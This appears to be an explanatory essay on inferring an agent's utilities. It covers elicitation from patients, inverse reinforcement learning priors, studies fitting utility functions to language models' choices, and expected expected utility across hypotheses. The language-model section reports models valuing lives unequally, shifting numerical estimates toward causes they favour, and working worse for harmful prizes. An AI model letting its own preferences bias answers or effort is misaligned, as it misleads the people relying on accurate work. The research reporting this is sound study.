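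In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013, first presented in 1998), Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues used the 55 interviews that had a utility for all 22 outcomes. They grouped the women by how much expected utility each would lose by following another woman's best testing strategy. Only four of the model's 18 strategies were best for any of the women at any of the four ages considered. The researchers then built a tree of yes-or-no questions about whether a new patient prefers one outcome to another, or to a stated gamble. Her answers assign her to a group, which is enough to recommend a strategy but not to find her utility function. The paper's tree for a teenager needs at most six questions, and its tree for a 45-year-old needs at most five. In tests on women left out of the training data, the loss from poor recommendations fell as the database grew. This loss was higher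 for 45-year-olds, whose best strategy is more sensitive to small differences in utility.

In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013, first presented in 2000), Chajewska and Koller estimate a full prior distribution. They assume that the population contains several types of people, utilities within each type follow a normal distribution, and answers contain random errors. For a single utility, the best estimate is then an average of the person's answer and the mean for her type, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the mean is 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.1 both for utilities within the type and for errors in answers. If a woman answers 0.9, her estimated utility is 0.75. If she gives nine answers that average 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.87.

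In simulations, using the prior in this way reduced the error in the estimates. The prior can still mislead the observer about an unusual person, because it pulls their answers towards the average. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking extra questions when a person's answers are very improbable under the prior.

Chajewska and Koller's results for real people are weaker. They used 51 women who had completed the interview and found that a model with three types fitted best, but three was the largest number they tried. In simulations with two types and only 10 to 100 people, their method always found the same pair of structures, whatever the true ones were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get close to the true structures. They say that the database was too small to reveal the true structure of the population's utilities.

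A population prior avoids part of the problem with coordinates, because the share of women who prefer one gamble to another is the same whatever units the researcher uses. But a normal distribution does depend on the units, since 1/u(B) is not normally distributed if u(B) is, and 51 people provide little evidence about the distribution's shape. The 1998 paper set the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy at 1 and the woman's own death at 0, on the presumption that death is "equally abysmal for everyone". This choice of scale doesn't affect which strategy is best for each woman, but it does affect the size of the losses that the method adds up when it groups the women.

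### Three ways to use a feasible set

Often there is no comparable population, and the observer has only the set of reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to use this set to choose a policy for a new environment: best-case, worst-case and average-case.

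The earlier two-room example shows how they differ. An agent that usually presses the right-hand button may like the button itself or room Y, which it leads to. Someone then swaps the wires, and a helper has to press the buttons on the agent's behalf, starting in Y. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best possible total reward.

| Helper's policy after the swap | Shortfall if the agent likes room Y | Shortfall if it likes the button |
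|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 9 |
| Always right | 9 | 0 |
| Each button half the time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A best-case method picks any reward function in the feasible set and treats it as the agent's own. The result is perfect if the guess is right and 9 short of perfect if it is wrong. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no reason to expect such a guess to be good, and that these methods don't estimate how much worse the result would be if the guess were wrong.

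That paper proposes a worst-case method, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. In the example, that policy presses each button half the time, which guarantees a shortfall of at most 4.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the helper needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee. They use no prior because the observer knows only that the true reward function is in the feasible set.

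The worst-case method uses no prior, but it still depends on the unit of reward. If the observer doubles the rewards in the button hypothesis, the preferences it describes stay the same, but the helper should now press the right-hand button two thirds of the time, and the guaranteed shortfall rises to 6. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst case can be infinitely bad for every policy, so the observer has to limit their size. In the paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it is unclear what bias such a limit introduces, and add that the worst-case method can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

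An average-case method weights the shortfall under each reward function by that function's probability. If the room hypothesis has a probability of 0.6, the average shortfall is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for always pressing left and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for always pressing right. The helper should therefore press left, but a different prior could change this.

### A uniform prior that favours some policies

The simplest prior gives every reward function the same density. This prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite and no rescaling can make it 1. Since the feasible set is also unbounded, the average shortfall does not exist. Ramachandran and Amir proposed the usual substitute in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It limits every reward to between −1 and 1 and treats all combinations as equally likely, which makes it a uniform distribution over a cube with one dimension for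 each reward.

Lazzati and Metelli use a small example to show that the uniform prior makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. A hall has one button that keeps the agent there and another that sends it to an office, where both buttons keep it in the office. A policy names a button for each room, so there are four policies. A very patient agent stays in the hall only if the reward for staying is higher than the rewards for both office buttons. Under the prior, these three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, so the reward for staying is the highest with probability 1/3. Each of the two policies that stay in the hall therefore has probability 1/6, and each of the two that leave has probability 1/3.

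This is because the office gives the agent two chances of a high reward. If the office had ten buttons, the probability of leaving would be 10/11. That may be reasonable if the buttons do ten different things, but not if the observer has listed one activity ten times.

Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a set in which every policy has the same volume. For an agent that makes no mistakes, any reward function that makes the observed policy optimal has the form

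r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − loss(s, a),

where the loss is zero for the action the agent takes and at least zero for the others. Instead of limiting the rewards, they limit V(s) to between −C₁c and C₁c and each loss to at most C₂. With n states and k actions, these ranges have a volume of (2C₁c)ⁿ × C₂^(n(k−1)). Converting V and the losses back into rewards multiplies the volume by a factor D, which depends on where the policy leads. Setting c = D^(−1/n) for each policy cancels this factor, so all policies without randomness have the same volume. In the example, each of the four gets a probability of 1/4. Lazzati and Metelli do not claim that real agents' rewards follow this distribution. They use it as a device for averaging.

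### The average reward repeats old actions

A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the best policy under the average reward function, or reward centroid, also has the smallest average shortfall. The helper therefore only needs the centroid to find that policy.

For an agent that follows the softmax choice rule over many steps, every reward function that fits the policy π is (1/β) ln π(a | s) plus a shaping term, which depends on an arbitrary function V of the state. The corresponding replacement prior lets each V(s) range evenly from −C₁ to C₁, so the shaping term averages to zero and the centroid is

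r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s).

In the two-room example with β = 2, this gives about −0.08 for pressing the right-hand button and −0.98 for pressing the left, in either room. The difference is 0.9, as under the button hypothesis. A helper using the centroid would keep pressing the right-hand button after the wires were swapped, even though no observation had counted against the room hypothesis. For every reward function under which the agent likes room Y, the prior includes another under which it dislikes Y equally and likes the button enough to make up for it, so the two attitudes to the room cancel out in the average.

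Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the 2017 paper that introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had already discussed this reward and shown that it could fail in new environments. They defend the reward as the choice that minimises average error when the observer has no further information.

Their simulations use a ten-by-ten grid with five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). In the new environment, the directions are reversed, so the action that originally moved the agent right moves it left. One demonstrator made no mistakes, moving right for a few steps and then stopping. For such a demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to the others on each visited square, and 1/5 to every action on unvisited squares. The resulting policy favored repeating the demonstrated actions on the same squares. It was similar to a policy designed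 to match how often the demonstrator took each action on each square, except that it gave all visited squares equal weight. Results were similar for noisy demonstrators.

The simulations show what the method does, but they don't measure whether it serves the demonstrator. If the demonstrator had moved right to reach the square where it stopped, it would have wanted the opposite action in the reversed grid.

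### Whether equal weight on policies is neutral

A prior that gives policies equal weight in one environment can give them unequal weight in another. Suppose an observer watches an agent in a hall where neither button moves it, and uses the replacement prior for that environment with C₁ = C₂ = 1. One button is then rewired to move the agent permanently to a second room. For a very patient agent, the calculation in Lazzati and Metelli's proof implies that the prior now gives staying a probability of 0.40 and leaving 0.60. An observer who started with the rewired hall would give each a probability of 0.5. The two observers would have different beliefs about what the agent wants only because they first watched it in different environments.

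The cube is also neutral in one sense. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it gives every deterministic policy the same average weight if the environment is drawn at random, with all transition probabilities equally likely. An observer who wants to be neutral across environments could therefore prefer the cube, even though it is biased in particular environments.

Equal weight on policies also means that what the agent does in one state provides no evidence about what it would do in another. The grid has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and in almost all of them the moves on different squares are unrelated. If all policies are equally likely, an observer who has seen the agent move right on 99 squares still gives each action a probability of 1/5 on the last square. This is why the centroid treats all actions on unvisited squares alike. Most people would expect the agent to move right again, because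 they think agents usually have goals that connect their actions. Lazzati and Metelli also derive a centroid for unequal weights, which could express this expectation, but the observer then has to choose the weights.

The problem with coordinates returns for noisy agents. In an example with one state and two actions, the replacement prior for a softmax agent is flat in the log-odds of choosing the first action. It therefore gives about twice as much weight to the agent choosing that action 80% to 90% of the time as to the agent choosing it 45% to 55% of the time. A prior that was flat in the percentage would give these ranges equal weight, because both are ten percentage points wide.

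### When choices outweigh the prior

Enough relevant evidence can make these disagreements disappear. In the holiday example, one prior was flat in u(B) and the other was flat in u(A). If the agent makes no errors and chooses B over the coin flip, u(B) must be at least 0.5. The probability that u(B) is above 0.75 is then 0.50 under the first prior and 0.33 under the second. If further questions narrow the range to between 0.70 and 0.71, the probabilities that u(B) is in the upper half of that range are 0.500 and 0.496. Over such a short interval, a prior that is flat in one set of coordinates is nearly flat in the other.

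The observer can learn the true value only if the prior did not rule it out. Both priors gave zero probability to values of u(B) below 0.1. If the true value is 0.05, the observer will never reach it, however many choices it sees. With noisy choices, the probability will concentrate just above 0.1 instead.

Observing an agent's choices doesn't change the relative probabilities of hypotheses that predict the same choices. Suppose an observer of the two rooms starts with a probability of 0.6 that the agent likes room Y and 0.4 that it likes the button. Under the original wiring with β = 2, both hypotheses predict that the agent will press the right-hand button 86% of the time, so even after a million presses the probabilities will still be 0.6 and 0.4. Once the wires are swapped, a single press of the right-hand button lowers the probability of the room hypothesis to 0.20, and three in a row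 lower it to below 0.01.

An observer can't distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite utility function, even by changing the environment. If the observer starts with odds of nine to one that the agent likes room Y and pursues it well, rather than hates Y and pursues it anyway, the odds will still be nine to one after watching the agent in every possible environment.

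## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are convenient agents to observe because they will answer thousands of questions, and a researcher can ask each one in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The researcher can then put the same model in a different situation and test whether a utility function fitted to its answers predicts what it does there.

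### Thousands of forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's rule to the results, giving every outcome an average utility and its own spread. As before, the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

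Larger models gave more coherent answers on three measures. Their answers formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Three random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but for the largest models the probability was below 1%. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' answers to new questions more accurately. Larger models also favoured one option more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness.

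This last measure differs from the completeness axiom, which an agent satisfies even if it is indifferent between all options. The measure also can't distinguish strong preferences from low noise.

When a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), the noise rule is known exactly, because the model computes a score for each possible answer and picks one by the softmax rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the scores as utilities. Their unit depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that Helzner varied. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice without changing the scores. But the scores belong to the labels "A" and "B" in a particular prompt, so they can also reflect a bias toward one of the letters. For this reason, the study distinguishes coherence about economic content from indifference to irrelevant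 features of the question.

### Lotteries and exchange rates

A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't show how a model treats risk, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller for larger models, whether the question stated the probabilities or the models had to estimate them, as in a question about a future election.

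The utilities of the prizes came from how consistently the models chose between sure outcomes. The test therefore checks the assumption behind both noise rules, that the same utility differences determine models' attitudes to gambles and how often they make mistakes. This seems roughly true for large models.

Mazeika and colleagues then estimated how models trade one good against another. For each good they fitted a curve to the utility of having N units:

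U(N) = a ln N + b.

N units of one good are worth M units of another if the two curves give them the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. The exchange rate is the same at every quantity only if both curves have the same a. For example, suppose a is 1 for the first good and 1.2 for the second, and one unit of the second is worth ten of the first. Then 100 units of the second are worth about 2,500 of the first, or 25 each.

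Changing the zero and unit for all of a model's utilities doesn't affect these exchange rates, because both sides of the equation change in the same way. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of larger models are more alike, as measured by cosine similarity, which depends on the zero but not the unit. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, their rankings are opposite, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. Adding 10 to every utility raises the similarity to 0.99. If each model's utilities are first shifted to average zero, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation, which is −1 in this example.

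| Result | Depends on the zero | Depends on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of cycles | No | No |
| Accuracy on new questions | No | No |
| Whether a lottery's utility equals the average for its prizes | No | No |
| Size of the lottery errors, compared between models | No | Yes |
| Exchange rates within one fit | No | No |
| Exchange rates between goods from separate fits | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine similarity between models | Yes | No |
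| Standard deviation of an outcome's utility across models | Yes | Yes |

A researcher could give every model's utilities the same average and spread, which would make all the comparisons between models well defined. The comparisons would then be about the pattern of each model's preferences over this particular list of outcomes, but they wouldn't show that two models care equally strongly about anything.

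### Option order and neutral answers

In tests on GPT-4o and a smaller version, Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question or relabelled the options. The order of the options mattered more. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

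Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Treating such answers as a 50% chance of each option made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models. But a bias towards A that decides close cases would produce the same pattern even if the options were not equally good. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $4,000, the averaging would make the car exactly equal in value to $3,000 and also to $4,000.

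Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries, using the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. On a four-point scale without it, its answers formed a hierarchy of countries. Khan and colleagues see this as evidence that the preferences are largely a product of the question format.

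They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates. The results would also be compatible if GPT-4o had slight leanings that appear only when it has to choose, but a ten-to-one exchange rate is not slight. A better test would keep the neutral option and offer five American lives against one Japanese life. An agent that values all lives equally would save the five, while one with the fitted exchange rate would save the one.

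Allowing neutral answers also affects how well a model's stated values match its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 language models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then derived a second ranking of the values from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped those answers. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because few decisive answers were left. Forced choice can thus make a model seem inconsistent when it has no settled ranking of the values.

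### More of a good thing

A utility function can fit a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes well and still fail on slight variations of those outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

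Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices didn't consistently reflect this ranking when they compared each version with a different outcome. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one was the most coherent, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Letting these models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

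A noisy agent can easily fail this test. Suppose the true probability of choosing each version rises in equal steps from 20% to 80%, and the observer sees 20 independent choices at each step. The observed frequencies would still fall between some steps by chance in at least 73% of sequences. Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which removes most of this randomness, so chance probably explains few of their failures. But a sequence also passes if the model always picks the same side, so the scores depend on how closely matched the statements were. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices changed little between the worst and best versions.

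Thurstone's rule can also fit some of these failures if each outcome has its own spread. For example, if the alternative has an average utility of 0 and a spread of 1, a version with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 is chosen over it 76% of the time. A better version with an average of 1.2 and a spread of 2 is chosen over the alternative only 70% of the time, though it is chosen over the worse version 54% of the time. The rule can therefore fit a model's choices well even if the model does not choose better versions over the alternative more often than worse ones.

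### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

None of these answers had consequences for the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted Thurstone's rule to the choices of seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They fitted each model separately in each domain and shifted its utilities to average zero. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

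The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome each would fund.

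Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse, and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility prizes.

| Comparison | First entry judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
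| High-utility prize against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility prizes did not detectably change the quality of the models' work, either overall or for any combination of model and task, whereas the plea for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays did not change the result. In a check on programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a high-utility prize, 59.5% with a low-utility prize and 57.3% with no prize.

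Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes don't show that those outcomes motivate it, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They add that such preferences could still affect behaviour in other settings. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### What the fitted numbers say about incentives

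The main comparison does not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale, because the researchers chose the prizes by their rank in each model's own ordering. They also tested whether larger utility gaps between prizes led to larger differences in quality, and found no reliable trend. This test is weaker because it combines gaps from 28 separate fits as if a gap of 2 meant the same in each. The regression adjusts for differences in average results between models, tasks and domains, but not for differences in the unit between fits.

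The zero point of the utility scale matters for measuring how much a model gains by winning the contest. That gain is the utility of the prize minus the utility of nothing being funded, but the list of outcomes did not include nothing being funded. In the fit for DeepSeek V3.2, saving 60 people from Kenya has a utility of 1.73 and saving one person from Russia has a utility of −1.66. The negative number only means that the outcome is below average for the list. Saving the 60 people would be worth 11 times as much as saving the one person if saving nobody had a utility of −2, but 1.4 times as much if saving nobody had a utility of −10.

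The models did better after the plea for effort, so the low-utility prizes had not already drawn their best work. High-utility prizes also gave no reliable advantage over a contest with no prize. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed. An agent that gives the promise a probability of 1% has only a hundredth of the incentive it would have if it were certain, and the study did not measure what the models believed.

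The models did worse work for harmful prizes, so they did not ignore the consequences altogether. They may have disliked the outcome, or training may have taught them to hold back when a request mentions something harmful. If they disliked the outcome, quality should fall gradually as the prize becomes worse than no funding. To test this, researchers would need to put the harmful causes and "nothing is funded" in the same set of forced choices.

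### Behaviour that does follow preferences

According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, told language models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times a model tried before giving up, and separately asked how much it liked the idea of a donation to that recipient. The correlation between the two was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and had at most 17 recipients per model, so only the correlation for Claude Opus 4.8 is clearly larger than chance would produce. That result still differs from Zhou and Ackerman's,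 who found no link between models' preferences and their effort.

In another of their experiments, the models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause would get it if the estimate fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. The model's answer directly determined which cause got the donation, whereas in the writing contest better work could only improve the chance of winning. But the experiment compared plainly good causes with plainly bad ones, and did not use a ranking fitted to each model.

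Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Without tools, GPT-5.5 more often chose activities that it had rated highly, with a correlation of about 0.8. It had also rated how good each activity would be for the friends, and those ratings predicted its choices almost as well, so it may partly have been trying to help them. The correlation nearly disappeared when the model could use a coin-flipping tool.

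### Two explanations of the gap

Forced-choice answers may be the wrong behaviour to fit. These answers have no consequences, so the fitted utility function may describe how a model talks about outcomes, while something else determines what it does. Alternatively, a model may have no single utility function that covers both answering questions and acting, and the weight it gives each outcome may depend on the context.

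In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new. The models then played three games in which players could benefit themselves at the expense of a partner or the environment. For each setting, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how noisy its choices were and, in the games, how far ahead it planned.

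All three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the tests, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. Both payoffs are in the same tokens, so the choice of unit does not explain the difference. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games, but that comparison depends partly on how the researchers converted environmental benefits into a common scale. In the last round, when there was no future to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the utilities from the tests predicted.

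Models fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. This favours the first explanation, because it suggests that the games revealed something stable that the tests missed. But Abels and colleagues carried over the estimates of noise and planning along with the preferences, and either of those estimates could explain the success. The three games were also similar to one another.

Evidence from more kinds of behaviour would better distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could fit one ranking of the same outcomes to a model's persistence at failing tasks, another to the shifts in its estimates and a third to its choices in games. If these rankings agreed with each other but not with the forced-choice answers, the problem would lie in the forced-choice answers. If the rankings also disagreed with each other, no single utility function would describe the model.

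The writing contest could also let the model choose, before it starts work, which of two outcomes the sponsor should fund if it wins. If the model chose the outcome it had ranked higher but wrote no better when that outcome was at stake, its ranking would hold in both settings, but its preference would not affect its effort. If its choice did not follow the ranking, even its choices between outcomes would depend on the setting.

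## Acting for an agent whose preferences are uncertain

Suppose a helper has to weigh human lives against chicken lives on someone else's behalf. The helper thinks there is a 50% chance that this person values the two equally and a 50% chance that they value a human life a million times as much. If the helper sets the value of a human life at 1 under both hypotheses, a chicken's life is worth either 1 or 0.000001. The average is about 0.5, so the helper will treat a human life as worth about two chickens. If the helper instead sets the value of a chicken's life at 1, a human life is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages to about 500,000, and the helper will give up hundreds of thousands of chickens to save one person.

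Both scales describe both hypotheses correctly and use the same probabilities. The answers differ by a factor of 250,000 because averaging across hypotheses depends on the size of the utilities, which the person's preferences don't determine.

### Expected expected utility

The helper's rule in this example was to work out how good each option is under each hypothesis, then average the results using the probabilities of the hypotheses:

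EEU(x) = Σ P(h) × EU_h(x),

where EU_h(x) is the expected utility of option x under hypothesis h. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, uses the term expected expected utility for this average, because it takes one expectation over outcomes and another over utility functions. Boutilier warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to the exact representation of the utility functions.

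For example, a travel agent has to book one of three trips, a, b or c, for a client. The table shows each trip's utility under two hypotheses about the client. The last three columns show the expected expected utility of each trip after the travel agent multiplies the second utility function by 1, 3 or 10.

| Trip | Hypothesis 1 (probability 0.7) | Hypothesis 2 (probability 0.3) | EEU, × 1 | EEU, × 3 | EEU, × 10 |
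|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 2.52 |

The best trip is a in the first case, c in the second and b in the third, although the hypotheses and their probabilities are the same in all three. Trip c becomes the best when the multiplier passes 1.33, and trip b when it passes 4.67. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which trip is best. If the travel agent adds 5 to every utility under hypothesis 2, the expected expected utility of every trip rises by the same amount, 1.5.

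Some options are not the best at any scale. A trip with utilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would always lose to c, which is better under both hypotheses. A trip with a utility of 0.45 under both would also always lose to c. Even without c, it would lose to at least one of a and b at any scale, although neither is better under both hypotheses. This is because a coin flip between a and b has an expected utility of 0.5 under each hypothesis.

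### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon show exactly how the scale affects the decision. Take any representative of hypothesis h. Let m_h be the lowest utility it gives to any outcome, and let s_h, its scale, be the difference between the highest and the lowest. Let N_h(x) be the expected utility of option x after rescaling the function to run from 0 to 1. Then EU_h(x) = s_h × N_h(x) + m_h, and substituting this into the formula for expected expected utility gives

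EEU(x) = Σ P(h) × (s_h × N_h(x) + m_h)

= Σ P(h) × s_h × N_h(x) + Σ P(h) × m_h.

The last sum doesn't mention x. It adds the same amount to every option, so the helper can drop it without changing which option is best. Dividing what remains by the positive number Σ P(h′) × s_h′ doesn't change the ranking either, and leaves

Σ L(h) × N_h(x), where L(h) = P(h) × s_h / Σ P(h′) × s_h′.

Fallenstein and Stiennon call L(h) the loudness of the hypothesis. The loudnesses add up to 1 across the hypotheses and multiply the normalised utilities as probabilities would. With a multiplier of 3, the loudness of hypothesis 2 is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. The travel agent would make the same booking if both functions ran from 0 to 1 and hypothesis 2 had a probability of 0.56. The best booking is a when the loudness of hypothesis 2 is below 0.36, c when it is between 0.36 and 0.67, and b when it is above 0.67.

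A helper chooses both a probability and a scale for each hypothesis, but only their product affects the decision. The probabilities alone therefore do very little to determine it. Even if hypothesis 2 had a probability of only 1%, multiplying its utilities by 200 would make b the best trip. The exception is a hypothesis under which the client is indifferent between all options, because its scale is 0 and so its loudness is 0, however probable it is.

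Treating loudness as a degree of belief can give the wrong probabilities for facts about the client. Suppose hypothesis 1 has probability 70% and hypothesis 2 has probability 30%, and the client owns hiking boots with probability 10% under the first and 80% under the second. Fallenstein and Stiennon show that the scale does not change such conditional probabilities, because it multiplies the weight of every possible world in which the same hypothesis is true by the same factor. But the overall probability that the client owns boots is 31%, and a travel agent who used loudness in place of probability, with a multiplier of 3 for hypothesis 2, would put it at 49%. The loudness figures also depend on normalising each utility function to run from 0 to 1, and a different normalisation would change them without changing what the agent books.

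### Strength of preference across hypotheses

The travel agent may have no way to find out the right scale. Fallenstein and Stiennon wrote their note about a powerful AI system that is unsure what humanity would want after long reflection. When people are uncertain about morality, they sometimes feel that more is at stake on one view than on another, and the philosopher William MacAskill has argued that such intuitions often give grounds for comparing the stakes. Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that they always do. They think the case for comparing is weaker still when someone is learning the preferences of another VNM agent, because the utility function then only describes the agent's behaviour, and changing the function's scale doesn't change that behaviour.

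The client's choices cannot show how to compare utilities across hypotheses, because she has only one set of preferences. She can choose between a and b, but she never has to choose between getting a as a person who fits hypothesis 1 and getting b as a person who fits hypothesis 2. Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that the helper might as well directly choose the loudnesses, which combine probability with scale. They acknowledge that this makes it harder for people to use their intuitions about how probable each hypothesis is.

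The travel agent could scale the two utility functions by measuring both in dollars, but this assumes that a dollar matters equally to the client under both hypotheses. A client who offers more money may care more about holidays or less about money. Suppose the client would pay $200 to exchange b for a under hypothesis 1, and $600 to exchange a for b under hypothesis 2. Measured in dollars, the second function gets three times the scale of the first, and c is the best trip. Suppose the same client would also give up two days of leave for the better trip under hypothesis 1, and one day under hypothesis 2. Measured in days of leave, the second function gets half the scale of the first, and a is the best trip. All four figures can be true together, and choosing days assumes that a day of leave matters equally under both hypotheses.

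Boutilier used the axioms of decision theory to ask when expected expected utility leads to sensible decisions. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes the resulting condition, called extremum equivalence. All the utility functions the agent might have must share the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and the value of each must be the same in all of them.

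This works because each utility can be read as a probability. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, an option's utility under a hypothesis is the probability of the best outcome that would make a gamble between the two exactly as good as the option. The best and worst outcomes are the same under every hypothesis, so averaging these probabilities gives the overall probability of the best outcome, and maximising expected expected utility means maximising that probability. The condition still includes the assumption that the best outcome is equally valuable to the agent whichever hypothesis is true, which no choice can confirm. An observer of bets has to make a similar assumption, that money is equally valuable to the bettor in different states of the world.

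The travel agent's hypotheses don't meet the condition, because trip a is the best outcome under one and the worst under the other. The travel agent could add outcomes until both hypotheses agree on the best and the worst, perhaps a free year of travel at the top and a stay in hospital at the bottom. If the gap between a and b is 2% of the range between those extremes under hypothesis 1 and 6% under hypothesis 2, the multiplier is 3. A different pair of extremes could give a different multiplier.

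Houlding considers extremum equivalence too strong for many problems. It excludes a person who doesn't know whether she prefers apples or bananas when those are the only outcomes. Even if all her hypotheses agree on the best and worst outcomes, she may want to allow for caring more about those outcomes under one hypothesis than another.

Houlding's alternative is for decision-makers who are unsure of their own tastes. They compare combinations of an outcome and a "state of mind", meaning a set of preferences they might turn out to have. In one example, a patient has to choose between treatments. Each result has a score t for speed of recovery and a score s for mildness of side effects, both from 0 to 1. In the first state of mind only t matters, and in the second the patient values the average of t and s. The patient judges that the best and worst combinations are a perfect and a terrible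 result in the first state of mind, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. She considers a perfect result in the second state of mind as good as a 70% chance of the best combination, and a terrible one as good as a 20% chance. The second utility function is therefore

0.2 + 0.5 × (s + t)/2.

Houlding prints 0.3 and 0.4 in place of 0.2 and 0.5, which doesn't match the patient's answers.

The second function now has half the scale of the first, and this can change the decision. Suppose the two states of mind are equally likely. A faster treatment has t = 0.8 and s = 0, and a slower, milder one has t = 0.5 and s = 1. If both functions ran from 0 to 1, the slower treatment would have the higher expected utility, 0.625 to 0.6. On the patient's scale, the faster one is better.

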